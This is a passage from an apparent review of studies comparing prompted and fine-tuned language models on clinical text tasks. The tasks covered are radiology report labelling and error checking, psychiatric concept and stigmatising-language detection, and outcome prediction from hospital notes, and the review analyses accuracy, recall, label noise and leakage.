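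On test reports from hospitals in Aachen and Cologne, GPT-4o got 60,618 of 61,488 labels right (98.6%). Because each report had about 27 labels, only 1,726 of the 2,271 reports (76%) had every label right. If the errors had been spread at random, about 68% of reports would have had every label right, so the errors were somewhat concentrated in difficult reports. A medical student checked the labels by correcting GPT-4o's answers, not by labelling the reports from scratch, and may have overlooked some errors.

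GPT-4o did much worse at recognising uncertainty. The manual check found uncertain labels in 238 of the test reports, and GPT-4o detected 147 of these (62%).

Kreutzer and colleagues then used GPT-4o's labels to train neural networks to detect the same findings in the X-ray images. They trained each network twice, once counting "uncertain" as present and once as absent. The average AUROC was 0.80 and 0.81, respectively, for the clavicle, 0.80 both times for the elbow, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the thumb. None of the differences was significant, but a significant difference was unlikely because GPT-4o had marked only about 0.5% of the training and validation labels as uncertain.

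The networks detected common findings such as clavicle fractures well (AUROC 0.95) but did poorly on some rarer ones such as swelling around the clavicle (0.59 and 0.70). Swelling is hard to see on an X-ray, and Kreutzer and colleagues did not train a network on human labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much the label errors contributed to the poor results.

### How high accuracy can hide missed findings

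Most of the findings on such a form are absent from any one report. In the 233 clavicle reports from Aachen, the nine findings common enough to analyse were present 436 times among 6,058 labels, so a program that marked everything absent would be right about 93% of the time. GPT-4o could have missed all 12 cases of swelling and lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Kreutzer and colleagues scored the extracted labels only by accuracy, and GPT-4o's 98.6% does not measure what share of the findings it found.

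For a finding present in a share p of reports, accuracy equals p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity, where specificity is the share of negative reports that the model marks as negative. If 5% of reports have the finding and the model misses half of them but raises no false alarms, its accuracy is 97.5%.

### Eighteen findings in chest CT reports

The same problem appears in *Development of a Large-Scale Dataset of Chest Computed Tomography Reports in Japanese* (Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a Japanese BERT model to label 18 findings and compared it with zero-shot GPT-4o. The reports came from CT-RATE, a public dataset from a hospital in Istanbul. GPT-4o mini translated 22,778 of them into Japanese for developing the BERT model, and radiologists corrected the translations of another 150 for the test.

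The encoder had a higher F1 than GPT-4o on 11 findings, the same F1 on two and a lower F1 on five. The table shows five of the 18 findings.

| | Encoder, accuracy | Encoder, precision | Encoder, recall | Encoder, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiatal hernia | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 99.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 98.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
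| Peribronchial thickening (thick airway walls) | 96.0% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung) | 93.3% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The encoder classified peribronchial thickening correctly in 144 of the 150 reports, but all six errors were missed cases, so it found only 15 of the 21 cases. Marking every report negative would still have given an accuracy of 86%.

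On the uncorrected machine translations, the encoder had found 20 of those 21 cases. In one report it missed, the radiologists had changed "peribronchial thickening" to "bronchial wall thickening", which means much the same. The encoder had been trained only on machine translations, and this small change of wording was enough to cause an error.

Only the differences on lymphadenopathy and atelectasis were statistically significant, and with 18 findings about one such result could occur by chance. Label quality is another reason to doubt the lymphadenopathy result. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) compared CT-RATE's original labels, most of which came from another fine-tuned encoder, with labels from GPT-5.4. Cohen's kappa was above 0.80 for 17 findings but only 0.31 for lymphadenopathy. Radiologists reviewed a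 sample of 99 lymphadenopathy disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91. Some reports with a positive label mentioned only small lymph nodes that were not clearly abnormal.

The Japanese encoder was trained on those labels and seems to have been tested against them too. Part of its lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from learning the mistakes in the labels, much as the fine-tuned model in Essen learned local billing habits. Neither study tested this.

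### Heart reports and human annotators

*Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction* (Van der Loo, van der Valk and colleagues, 2025) compared local and commercial models, both prompted and fine-tuned, with human annotators. The study used 1,000 Dutch reports on coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries) and 1,000 on echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart), with 300 of each kept for testing. The table shows the best local model of each kind alongside GPT-4o. The culprit vessel is the artery that caused the patient's acute heart problem, and aortic regurgitation is a leak in the aortic valve.

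| | Pumping function, accuracy | Acute blockage, accuracy | Culprit vessel, accuracy | Aortic regurgitation, accuracy | Aortic regurgitation, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99.7% | 92.6% | 94.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 99.7% | 92.7% | 76.1% | 97.3% | 88.5% |
| Local encoder, fine-tuned | 98.4% | 79.3% | 63.4% | 84.3% | 20.1% |
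| Phi-4 (local), few-shot | 72.7% | 76.1% | 52.2% | 87.6% | 79.5% |

The local encoder's result on aortic regurgitation is an extreme example of high accuracy with poor recall. It labelled every report "none", which was correct for 84% of them. Its recall was 100% for "none" and zero for "mild", "moderate", "severe" and "no data", an average of 20%. The encoder had about 600 training reports, few of which described moderate or severe regurgitation.

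GPT-4o matched the annotators on most labels with prompting alone. Fine-tuning helped it most in identifying the culprit vessel, which often requires comparing several damaged arteries. Phi-4 never answered "no culprit", although that was the correct label for 52 test reports. GPT-3 had the same problem with the label "none" when classifying drug interactions. The human scores are slightly inflated because van der Loo and colleagues scored each annotator against a consensus that the annotator had helped to reach.

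### Finding mistakes in ultrasound reports

In *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect errors in ultrasound reports written in Chinese. Experienced radiologists inserted 1,303 errors of six kinds into 70% of 1,500 error-free reports. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on 1,050 of the reports and tested them on 300. They also tested nine larger models with a prompt containing seven example reports, one correct and six with errors.

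Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B detected six kinds of error in imaging reports with a macro-F1 of 0.739, compared with 0.547 for few-shot DeepSeek-V3, which has almost 50 times as many parameters. Averaged over the six kinds, Qwen3-14B found 71% of the errors and DeepSeek-V3 found 46%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was still 89%, because each report required six yes-or-no decisions and the right answer was "no" about 86% of the time.

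Few-shot Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than DeepSeek-V3, scoring 0.727, practically level with the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues also collected 300 reports with naturally occurring mistakes, on which Gemini scored 0.784 and Qwen3-14B 0.713. Fine-tuning let a model small enough to run in a hospital compete with the best commercial one, but it did not beat prompting in general. It also did not work for every model, as a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters reached only 0.330.

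Lai and colleagues break the scores down by kind of error for the best models only, which do not include DeepSeek-V3.

| F1 on inserted errors | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (such as a lesion without a size) | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Redundancy (irrelevant or repeated text) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Wrong unit or number | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Spelling or expression | 0.76 | 0.71 |
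| Conclusion not supported by the findings | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Location differs between findings and conclusion | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Qwen3-14B was better at detecting errors visible in the wording, while Gemini was better at finding missing details and unsupported conclusions, which takes more medical knowledge. Qwen3-14B had difficulty finding omissions even after training on more than 700 faulty reports, probably because an omission leaves no wrong word to recognise.

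Radiologists also had difficulty with the task. Two with over 15 years of experience scored 0.764 and 0.675, and two with four or five years scored 0.439 and 0.448.

### Mistakes in everyday reports

Prompting did far better in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two senior radiologists read 95,582 Chinese X-ray, CT and MRI reports and found errors in 4,431 (4.6%). A prompted Qwen3 model flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained an error. On 300 faulty reports, the model found and correctly categorised 96% of the errors, while three radiologists with three to ten years of experience managed 45% to 67%.

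The task was easier in one important respect than the ultrasound study's, which required knowledge of what a complete report should contain. Wang and colleagues counted an omission when something in the findings was missing from the conclusion, or the reverse, so the model only had to compare two parts of the report. Even so, Qwen3 detected omissions (F1 0.89) and contradictions (0.83) less well than wrong words (0.98). A typical contradiction is a report that describes a clear fracture line and then concludes that there is no definite fracture.

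A checker's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. In the ultrasound benchmark, where 70% of reports had an error, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B wrongly answered "yes" in roughly 3% of decisions where the correct answer was "no". With six decisions per report, that would mean a false alarm on about one in six correct reports. In 1,000 everyday reports, 46 of them with errors, it would raise around 160 false alarms, and staff might soon ignore the warnings.

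### Negation, hedging, old findings and wrong sides

Plain negation now causes few errors. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when an alert word such as "fracture" was negated in English reports from Taiwan. Given ten examples, GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 0.974. Encoders fine-tuned on 4,200 labelled reports reached 0.982 to 0.985, a small gain for so much labelling. Shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis" is riskier than a full sentence, because a model has to recognise the minus sign as "no".

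Hedged wording remains difficult to label. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist check labels that the LLM Doubao had assigned to individual sentences. Doubao marked an absent finding as present in only 2 of 289 negated sentences, but it agreed with the radiologist on only 63.5% of 96 hedged sentences. In most of the disagreements, Doubao answered "uncertain" where the radiologist chose yes or no. GPT-4o tended to make the opposite mistake on the bone X-ray reports.

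Similar wording can also require different labels. Under Weng and colleagues' rules, "acute infarct cannot be excluded" counts as a possible infarct (tissue death from a blocked artery). But if a report finds no infarct and suggests an MRI scan "to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated", the infarct counts as negated. People struggle with such phrases too. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* attributes many apparent model errors to the human annotators, and gives "no significant atrial enlargement" as an example of vague wording, since it could mean a normal atrium or a slightly enlarged one.

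Clearer instructions improve a model's agreement with the radiologist. Replacing Doubao with Claude Opus 4.7 raised Cohen's kappa from 0.546 to 0.654, and adding six rules about wording to the prompt raised it to 0.844. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying Doubao's errors on the same sentences, so the improvement on new reports may be smaller.

Models also report old findings as current, as GPT-4 did with the breast cancer reports. In the angiography reports, GPT-4o sometimes mistook a long-standing blockage for a new one. In 19 of 300 reports, few-shot GPT-4o reported an acute blockage that was not there, and fine-tuning reduced this to 6. Similarly, the Japanese encoder marked a medical device as present when a report mentioned changes after a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe) but did not say that a tube was still in place.

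Left-right errors often start with the radiologist, who might write "left" for a fracture of the right shin bone. In Wang and colleagues' study, Qwen3 detected such errors with an F1 of 0.94. A model that reads only the text can do this if the report is inconsistent about the side. If the report gives the wrong side throughout, the model cannot detect the error and will copy it into its labels.

### Label errors passed on to other models

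Developers often use labels from reports to train a model that reads the images. For several large public collections of chest X-rays, rule-based software extracted the labels from the reports, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Label errors affect the image model differently depending on whether they are random or systematic.

If labelling software flips each yes-or-no label at random with probability r, a kind of image that truly shows the finding with probability q will be labelled positive with probability q(1 − 2r) + r. With 10% of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.26. The order stays the same as long as r is below one half, so a model can still learn to rank the images correctly, although it needs more data. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital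 pathology images*, models that classify tissue slides tolerated up to 10% wrong labels on a binary task and 20% on lung and colon cancer.

More data does not remove systematic errors. Radiologists probably hedge most when a finding is faint, so an image model trained on the labels of an LLM that turns every "possible fracture" into "no fracture" would learn to miss faint fractures. Reporting conventions can also differ systematically. Li and colleagues found that Chinese radiologists who reread CT-RATE cases labelled as hiatal hernia considered only 33.9% reportable under their local practice. A model trained on the original labels would report far too many hernias by that standard.

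Li and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training labels of an image model. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.529, close to chance. Changing every "uncertain" label to "absent" lowered it only to 0.828, and changing them all to "present" lowered it to 0.785. This suggests that, in this dataset, counting uncertain findings as absent does less harm than counting them as present. The results don't allow a fair comparison of random and systematic errors, because the systematic changes affected only the uncertain labels.

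Text classifiers can learn an LLM's errors as well. Weng and colleagues trained encoders on labels from three LLMs, and these encoders scored lower than those trained on human labels. The average gap in F1 shrank from 0.042 with small training sets to 0.022 with large ones but did not close, as one would expect if some of the LLMs' errors were systematic. They also examined 29 alert words that one encoder got right after training on human labels but wrong after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them.

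The other 16 errors came from the encoder itself. Another encoder, BERT, recognised 97% of shorthand negations when trained on human labels but only 66% when trained on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, which itself recognised 97%. An LLM's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how well a model trained on its labels will do.

Errors in test labels can do more damage than errors in training labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease. Suppose an LLM labels all 1,000 patients with the disease correctly but has a specificity of 90%, so it also labels 900 healthy patients as ill. A perfect image model finds the 1,000 real cases and rejects the 900 false ones. Measured against the LLM's labels, its recall is 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. (The abstract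 links this figure to a specificity of 95%, but the result would then be 69%.)

In that simulation, the LLM and the image model made their errors independently. If the image model had instead learned to make the same 900 false diagnoses, its measured recall would be 100%, and it would look far better than the perfect model. Developers who train a model on an LLM's labels therefore need to test it on labels that people have checked.

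## Psychiatric signs and biased language in clinical notes

People seldom disagree about whether an imaging report describes a fracture, but it is harder to agree on whether a sentence shows that a patient has poor insight, or that the doctor who wrote it looked down on the patient. Researchers settle such cases with an annotation guideline, which is written rules about what counts. A model that lacks these rules can interpret the text correctly and still give the wrong label, as with the billing codes in Essen.

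### Psychiatric concepts in Spanish-language notes

In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani and colleagues used 2,000 sections of notes on 1,821 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist marked mentions of 136 concepts, mostly symptoms and behaviours. The scores cover the 109 concepts that appeared at least three times in both the training set and the 358 test documents. The labels record mentions, including negated ones, so they do not show which symptoms a patient had.

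The researchers tested 11 open models. Each prompt asked whether one document mentioned one concept, and the few-shot version also included up to five phrases that the annotators had marked for that concept. They fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,477 documents. The table shows five of the models.

| Macro-F1 | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-small (24B) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
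| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Aya-35B | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-nemo (12B) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

*Leveraging Natural Language Processing for Psychiatric Phenotyping from Spanish Electronic Health Records* (De La Hoz et al., 2025) describes the non-LLM system that beat every few-shot model, with a score of 0.85. The system searches notes for word patterns based on phrases that annotators marked in the training documents, so it needed the same labelled notes as fine-tuning, while the few-shot prompts used five phrases per concept. It covers only 88 of the concepts because its developers left out those that were rare or that annotators labelled inconsistently. The significance tests used the same 88 concepts for the LLMs, so the system's lead over prompting is real, but it scored about the same as the best fine-tuned models.

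The prompted models' main fault was answering yes too often. With five examples, Mistral-small had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.72. Fine-tuning raised its precision to 0.90 but its recall only to 0.85, so it mainly reduced false positives. Part of the gain may come from a change of format, since the fine-tuned models listed all the concepts in a document and quoted the supporting words for each, instead of answering 109 separate questions.

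Patterns still worked better than fine-tuned LLMs for concepts with fixed wording. Every test mention of a form of electroconvulsive therapy contained "tecar" or "tec-ar". The pattern system found them all, while the typical fine-tuned LLM found none. But every fine-tuned LLM beat the patterns on ten other concepts, including altered memory, which doctors describe in more varied ways.

### What examples add to a concept's name

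Examples raised the average F1 across the 11 models most for "low energy" (by 0.40), "poor insight" and "psychomotor delay" (0.39 each), and "hyperverbosity" (0.37). The zero-shot prompt gave only the name of each concept, so a good definition might have produced some of the same improvement.

An example can still convey things that a definition usually leaves out. The concept list has separate entries for "low energy" and "fatigue", and a dictionary definition of either would fit many of the same sentences. Phrases that the annotators marked as low energy show how they distinguished the two. Examples also show how this hospital's doctors write. A definition of poor insight might say that the patient does not recognise being ill, but doctors may record this in a stock phrase that shares no words with the definition.

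All the examples in this study were phrases that counted. This was a clear weakness, because they could show the range of phrases a concept covers but not which similar phrases fall outside it. This may explain why Mistral-nemo got worse with examples, as its precision fell from 0.49 to 0.26 while its recall rose from 0.53 to 0.88. Including a few near misses, labelled "no", might have prevented this.

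Fine-tuning needed few examples of a concept if the wording was consistent. The concepts that gained most, including "hypothymia" (low mood) and "altered prospection", improved by over 0.7 in average F1 compared with zero-shot prompting, although most of them had no more than 15 labelled mentions. Broad concepts such as "other addictions" hardly improved, because their wording in the test notes did not appear in the training notes.

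### Training on synthetic notes

A model fine-tuned on patients' notes may reveal parts of them, so hospitals are reluctant to share it. To avoid this problem, Frydman-Gani and colleagues had Llama3-70B write artificial notes. They gave it only short phrases that annotators had marked, after checking that none could identify a patient. Llama3-70B wrote a sentence around each phrase. They then combined 3,740 sentences into 1,223 short documents and fine-tuned Mistral-small on them.

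The resulting model, Mistral-small-psych, had a macro-F1 of only 0.49 at first. Llama3-70B had often added unrequested symptoms to the synthetic documents, and these had no labels, so the model learned to ignore them. The researchers then used the pattern system to add labels to the documents, increasing the total from 3,440 to 5,427. This raised the model's macro-F1 to 0.79, which is better than the best few-shot result and equal to Llama3-70B fine-tuned on real notes.

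The synthetic text was easy to produce, but both the phrases and the pattern system came from the real annotated notes, so a hospital with no annotations could not use the method as it stands. More synthetic text would probably not have helped much, since 750 documents already gave 0.78.

### Biased language in delivery notes

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language in Clinical Notes*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) studied words that can express a doctor's attitude towards a patient, such as "noncompliant" or "pleasant". They took 1,015 short passages containing such words from notes on births at Mount Sinai in New York. Clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatising, privileging (the word is used positively) or neutral. "Pt stated that she was just not happy" with her room counted as stigmatising, and "She has no complaints and is happy to go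 home today" as privileging.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 60% of the passages and tested them on 20%. For some prompts, they used software that has an LLM write candidate instructions, combines these with labelled examples from the training set, and keeps the combination that scores best on a development set. Like fine-tuning, this optimisation uses labelled data. The last column of the table gives results on 275 passages from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Med42 is a medical version of Llama.

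| Macro-F1 | Delivery notes | Boston notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples, passage only | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples, word named | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, optimised prompt | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Med42 70B, optimised prompt | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |

On the delivery notes, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters easily beat prompted models with 70 billion. Landi and colleagues explain that a model has to learn how a particular specialty expresses approval and disapproval, which matters more than medical knowledge. Their results support the point about medical knowledge, because BERT, which had no medical pretraining, came within about 0.01 of GatorTron.

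### Rules missing from the prompts

The rest of the explanation is less certain, because the prompts left out much of what the annotators had been told. The annotators judged a highlighted word, but the first prompt asked about the whole passage and did not say which word to judge. Naming the word gave the model no information about obstetrics, yet it raised Llama's score from 0.34 to 0.78, a far larger gain than any later step produced.

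The annotators were also told to label a passage "neutral" if the word referred to someone other than the patient or to no one, or if it was part of standard text. Under these rules, "Happy to cover regional analgesia" is neutral because the happy person is a clinician. Neither the handwritten prompts nor the optimised instructions include these rules, and one optimised instruction tells the model to consider the emotional tone, which could lead it to label that sentence as privileging. Over half of the delivery passages were neutral, so the omission could have affected many answers. The fine-tuned models could learn the rules from about 600 labelled passages. Landi and colleagues did not test a prompt with the annotators' own instructions, so their evidence does not fully support the advice in their title.

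Other studies suggest that a fuller prompt narrows the gap without always closing it. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tried four kinds of prompt on sentences from MIMIC-IV. One named the word to judge and listed five signs of stigma, such as doubting what the patient says. The best prompted model reached an F1 of 0.86 with no examples and 0.90 with 32, compared with 0.93 for an encoder fine-tuned on 3,543 sentences. (Since 64% of the sentences were stigmatising, always answering "yes" would score 0.78.)

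Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, found a wider gap. They put guidance from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse into Llama 3 8B's prompt and asked it to find stigmatising language about addiction in intensive care notes. The prompted model had a macro-F1 of 0.89, and a fine-tuned version of the same model had 0.97. On notes that contained a listed term, where the context decides the label, the prompted model scored 0.69 and the fine-tuned model 0.90.

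Even here the prompt may have been incomplete. It listed categories of stigmatising language with examples, but probably left out the exceptions in the researchers' labelling rules. Those rules excluded words in quotation marks and words attributed to the patient, so a note saying that a patient feels "stinking drunk" did not count as stigmatising.

### Transfer to other hospitals and specialties

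Fine-tuned models can lose their advantage when the notes come from somewhere else. GatorTron's score fell 31%, from 0.96 on the delivery notes to 0.66 on the Boston notes, although Landi and colleagues report the drop as 44%. Its lead over the best prompted model shrank from 0.09 to 0.04, and even the smaller lead may be inflated, because GatorTron's pretraining text included notes from the MIMIC database. Chen, Alfred and Cohen excluded GatorTron from their own tests for that reason. BERT did slightly worse on the Boston notes than Med42 with an optimised prompt.

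Landi and colleagues blame the change of specialty more than the change of hospital. They point out that when they trained GatorTron on the Boston notes, which cover several specialties, and tested it on the delivery notes, its score fell only 11%, from 0.80 to 0.71. But the 0.80 comes from about 55 test passages and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.91, so the true loss could be far larger or zero. On the delivery notes, a prompt optimised on Boston passages scored 0.77 with Med42 70B, which beat the fine-tuned GatorTron, but a fine-tuned Med42 with eight billion parameters reached 0.82, so neither prompting nor fine-tuning was consistently better away from its training data.

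The sampling method is another possible explanation. The researchers chose delivery passages at random, so common words dominate, and one word accounts for 127 of the 1,015 passages. Some words always had the same label, such as "angry" (stigmatising) and "believes" (neutral). A fine-tuned model could therefore do well partly by memorising each word's usual label. This would work less well on the Boston sample, which has five passages for each of 55 words, 13 of which never appear in the delivery passages. GatorTron did often fail when "angry" or "believes" had a new label in Boston. The study does not include a simple program that gives each word its most common training label, which would show how well memorisation alone performs.

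The Colombian models transferred better. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested them on 309 documents from a second psychiatric hospital, which the same team labelled under the same rules. On the 97 concepts common enough at both hospitals to compare, Aya-35B fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and Mistral-small from 0.86 to 0.81. Smaller models lost more. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.81 to 0.65, mainly because it missed more mentions. Mistral-small-psych fell from 0.81 to 0.73. This transfer was easier than one from a maternity ward to an emergency department, because both hospitals treat psychiatric patients in the same country.

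Scores can also fall when a label becomes more or less common. On notes from the University of Wisconsin, Sethi and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.98 when half the notes were stigmatising, as in its training data. On all 288,130 notes, of which 0.7% were labelled stigmatising, it scored 0.76. Nearly all the loss must have come from the stigmatising class, whose F1 works out at about 0.52. If recall stayed as high as in the balanced test, only about one in three of the notes the model flagged would have been labelled stigmatising.

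### Agreement between annotators

If trained annotators often disagree about a label, a model cannot match all of them. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of texts on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance. The correction matters in *Natural language processing to extract symptoms of severe mental illness*, an earlier study of psychiatric records, where annotators agreed on 93% of cases for insomnia and 91% for hallucinations, but kappa was 0.69 for insomnia and 0.81 for hallucinations. These figures imply that chance agreement was higher for insomnia (about 77%) than for hallucinations (about 53%), because one label was much more common for insomnia. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, therefore recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement alongside a single coefficient.

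In *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Khan and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for four kinds of stigma, such as worry about disclosing the infection. Their initial agreement was very low (kappa 0.29), and HIV specialists then settled the disagreements. The table lists annotator agreement and the best model scores for three studies of stigma. The delivery-note study measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive than kappa to uneven label frequencies.

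| | Annotator agreement | Fine-tuned, F1 | Prompted, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-related stigma | 0.29 (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Biased language, delivery notes | 0.86 (AC2) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Stigmatising language, MIMIC-IV | Above 0.9 (kappa) | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Both approaches did worst where people agreed least, though the HIV study also had only 230 sentences for training, validation and testing combined. Its fine-tuned GatorTron found 26 of the 46 positive labels in the test set, while Llama with five examples found 31 but produced more false positives. For negative self-image, prompted models with five examples scored up to 0.90, compared with 0.84 for GatorTron.

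In the Colombian study, fine-tuned models also did better on concepts with a higher kappa, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.61. Performance was slightly less correlated with how often a concept appeared in training (0.32 to 0.55). Clearer rules for the disputed concepts might therefore help as much as more labelled notes.

A model's score can, however, exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each depart from the guideline at random on a share e of yes-or-no labels. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree on 90% of texts, e is about 5.3%, and a model that followed the guideline perfectly would score 94.7% against either of them. Resolving disagreements jointly, as the Colombian team did for its test set, removes some of those errors and raises the score such a model would get.

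A fine-tuned model can exceed that limit if the annotators' departures are habitual rather than random, because it can learn the habits. According to the study's methods section, only 100 passages were labelled by all three clinicians, so most of the others seem to have been labelled by just one of them. Part of GatorTron's 0.96 on the delivery notes may therefore come from learning the three clinicians' habits.

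### Misreading a note or disagreeing with the guideline

Some of a prompted model's errors may be reasonable under a different definition, as with GPT-4's topic labels for COVID-19 articles. One delivery note describes a relative who is "unwilling to divulge" the patient's psychiatric history, and its label is neutral because "unwilling" does not refer to the patient. A model might answer "stigmatising" because it misreads "unwilling" as describing the patient. It might also read the sentence correctly but give the same answer because it treats the wording as unfair to the relative, which breaks only the guideline. Both errors lower F1 equally, but adding a rule to the prompt could fix the second.

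Sethi and colleagues provide some evidence on how common each kind of error is. An addiction specialist reviewed each model's false positives together with its explanations. The specialist sided with the prompted model in 22 of 186 cases and with the fine-tuned one in 10 of 93, so correcting the labels would have removed few of either model's false positives. Of the prompted model's false positives, 152 fell into a category for answers that were too sensitive or concerned stigma unrelated to substance use. Most of these seem to reflect a broader definition of stigma rather than a failure to understand the note.

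The review is limited because the specialist had helped create the original labels and saw the models' explanations, which could sway the decision in either direction. The explanations are poor evidence of why a model gave its answer, since the fine-tuned model changed its answer in 45 of the 93 cases when asked to explain. The specialist also did not review notes where the model and the label agreed, though both could be wrong.

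A better test would put the full annotation guideline in the prompt and run the model again. Errors that disappear were probably due to missing rules. Experts who do not know which label came from the model could then decide whether each remaining error contradicts the facts in the note, breaks a written rule, or involves a case the guideline does not cover. They should also check a random sample of cases where the two labels agree. Clinicians who have never seen the guideline could label the same notes. If they make the same "errors" as the prompted model, the guideline departs from ordinary clinical usage, and a hospital would have to choose between them.

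Clinicians may not be the right judges of biased language. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect only the clinicians' view and that patients may perceive the same words differently. A hospital that wants to know which notes would offend patients needs some labels from patients, who could agree with a model's labels even when those labels conflict with the clinicians' guideline.

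## Death, readmission and diagnosis predicted from hospital notes

A model can find a stigmatising word in the note itself, but it usually has to estimate from the patient's condition whether they will die in hospital or be readmitted within a month. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) draws the same distinction for diagnoses, between medical coding, which extracts diseases stated in the text, and outcome prediction, which infers them from symptoms and history. The strongest recent result for prompting comes from prediction tasks of this kind, even though they might seem to favour fine-tuned models, which can learn from thousands of past patients which signs came before which outcome.

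In *ClinicRealm* (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026), Zhu, Gao and colleagues conclude that leading zero-shot LLMs "now decisively outperform finetuned BERT models" on clinical notes. They compared 15 LLMs with five encoders on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two versions of the Boston hospital records. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the encoders on notes from 8,750 patients and tested on 200 others. GatorTron was the best encoder.

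| Outcome | Text | Best prompted LLM, AUROC | GatorTron, fine-tuned, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Notes from the first 24 hours | DeepSeek-R1, 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Death in hospital | Discharge summary | DeepSeek-V3.1, 97.9% | 91.5% |
| Readmission or death within 30 days of discharge | Discharge summary | o3-mini-high, 87.6% | 76.0% |

GatorTron's scores on discharge summaries come from the preprint, *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), in a version with results from April 2025.

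### When the text already contains the outcome

Doctors write a discharge summary after the stay has ended, so a model that reads one already has an account of what happened. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as leakage, and describe the task as document classification. Only the first-day notes test whether a model can predict a death in hospital. GPT-5 scored 89.8% on these notes, also slightly above GatorTron.

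To reduce leakage, they deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased". But a summary can still reveal a death by, for example, describing a decision to stop treatment or omitting take-home instructions. The 97.9% therefore measures how well a model recognises a death from the remaining clues. That could help with automated coding, but it cannot give advance warning of a death. In the preprint, Gemma 3, with only four billion parameters, reached 96.6% on the summaries, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, reached 97.6%. This small difference suggests that the task needs little medical judgement.

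Leakage may also affect the readmission result, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a true prediction. According to the preprint's patient counts, 17 of the 200 test patients died in hospital, yet all 200 have a readmission label (53 positive and 147 negative). The test therefore seems to include 17 people who could not have been readmitted, and Zhu and colleagues do not say how they labelled them. If they counted death within 30 days as positive, almost a third of the positive cases were deaths that the summaries already described.

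This would help explain why DeepSeek-R1, which had the preprint's highest AUROC for death, reached only 58.2% for readmission, not far above chance. If it gave the 17 patients a readmission probability near zero because patients who die cannot be readmitted, its AUROC could not exceed 36/53, or 68%, however well it ranked everyone else. Repeating the test on the 183 survivors would show whether this happened.

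### Two hundred test patients

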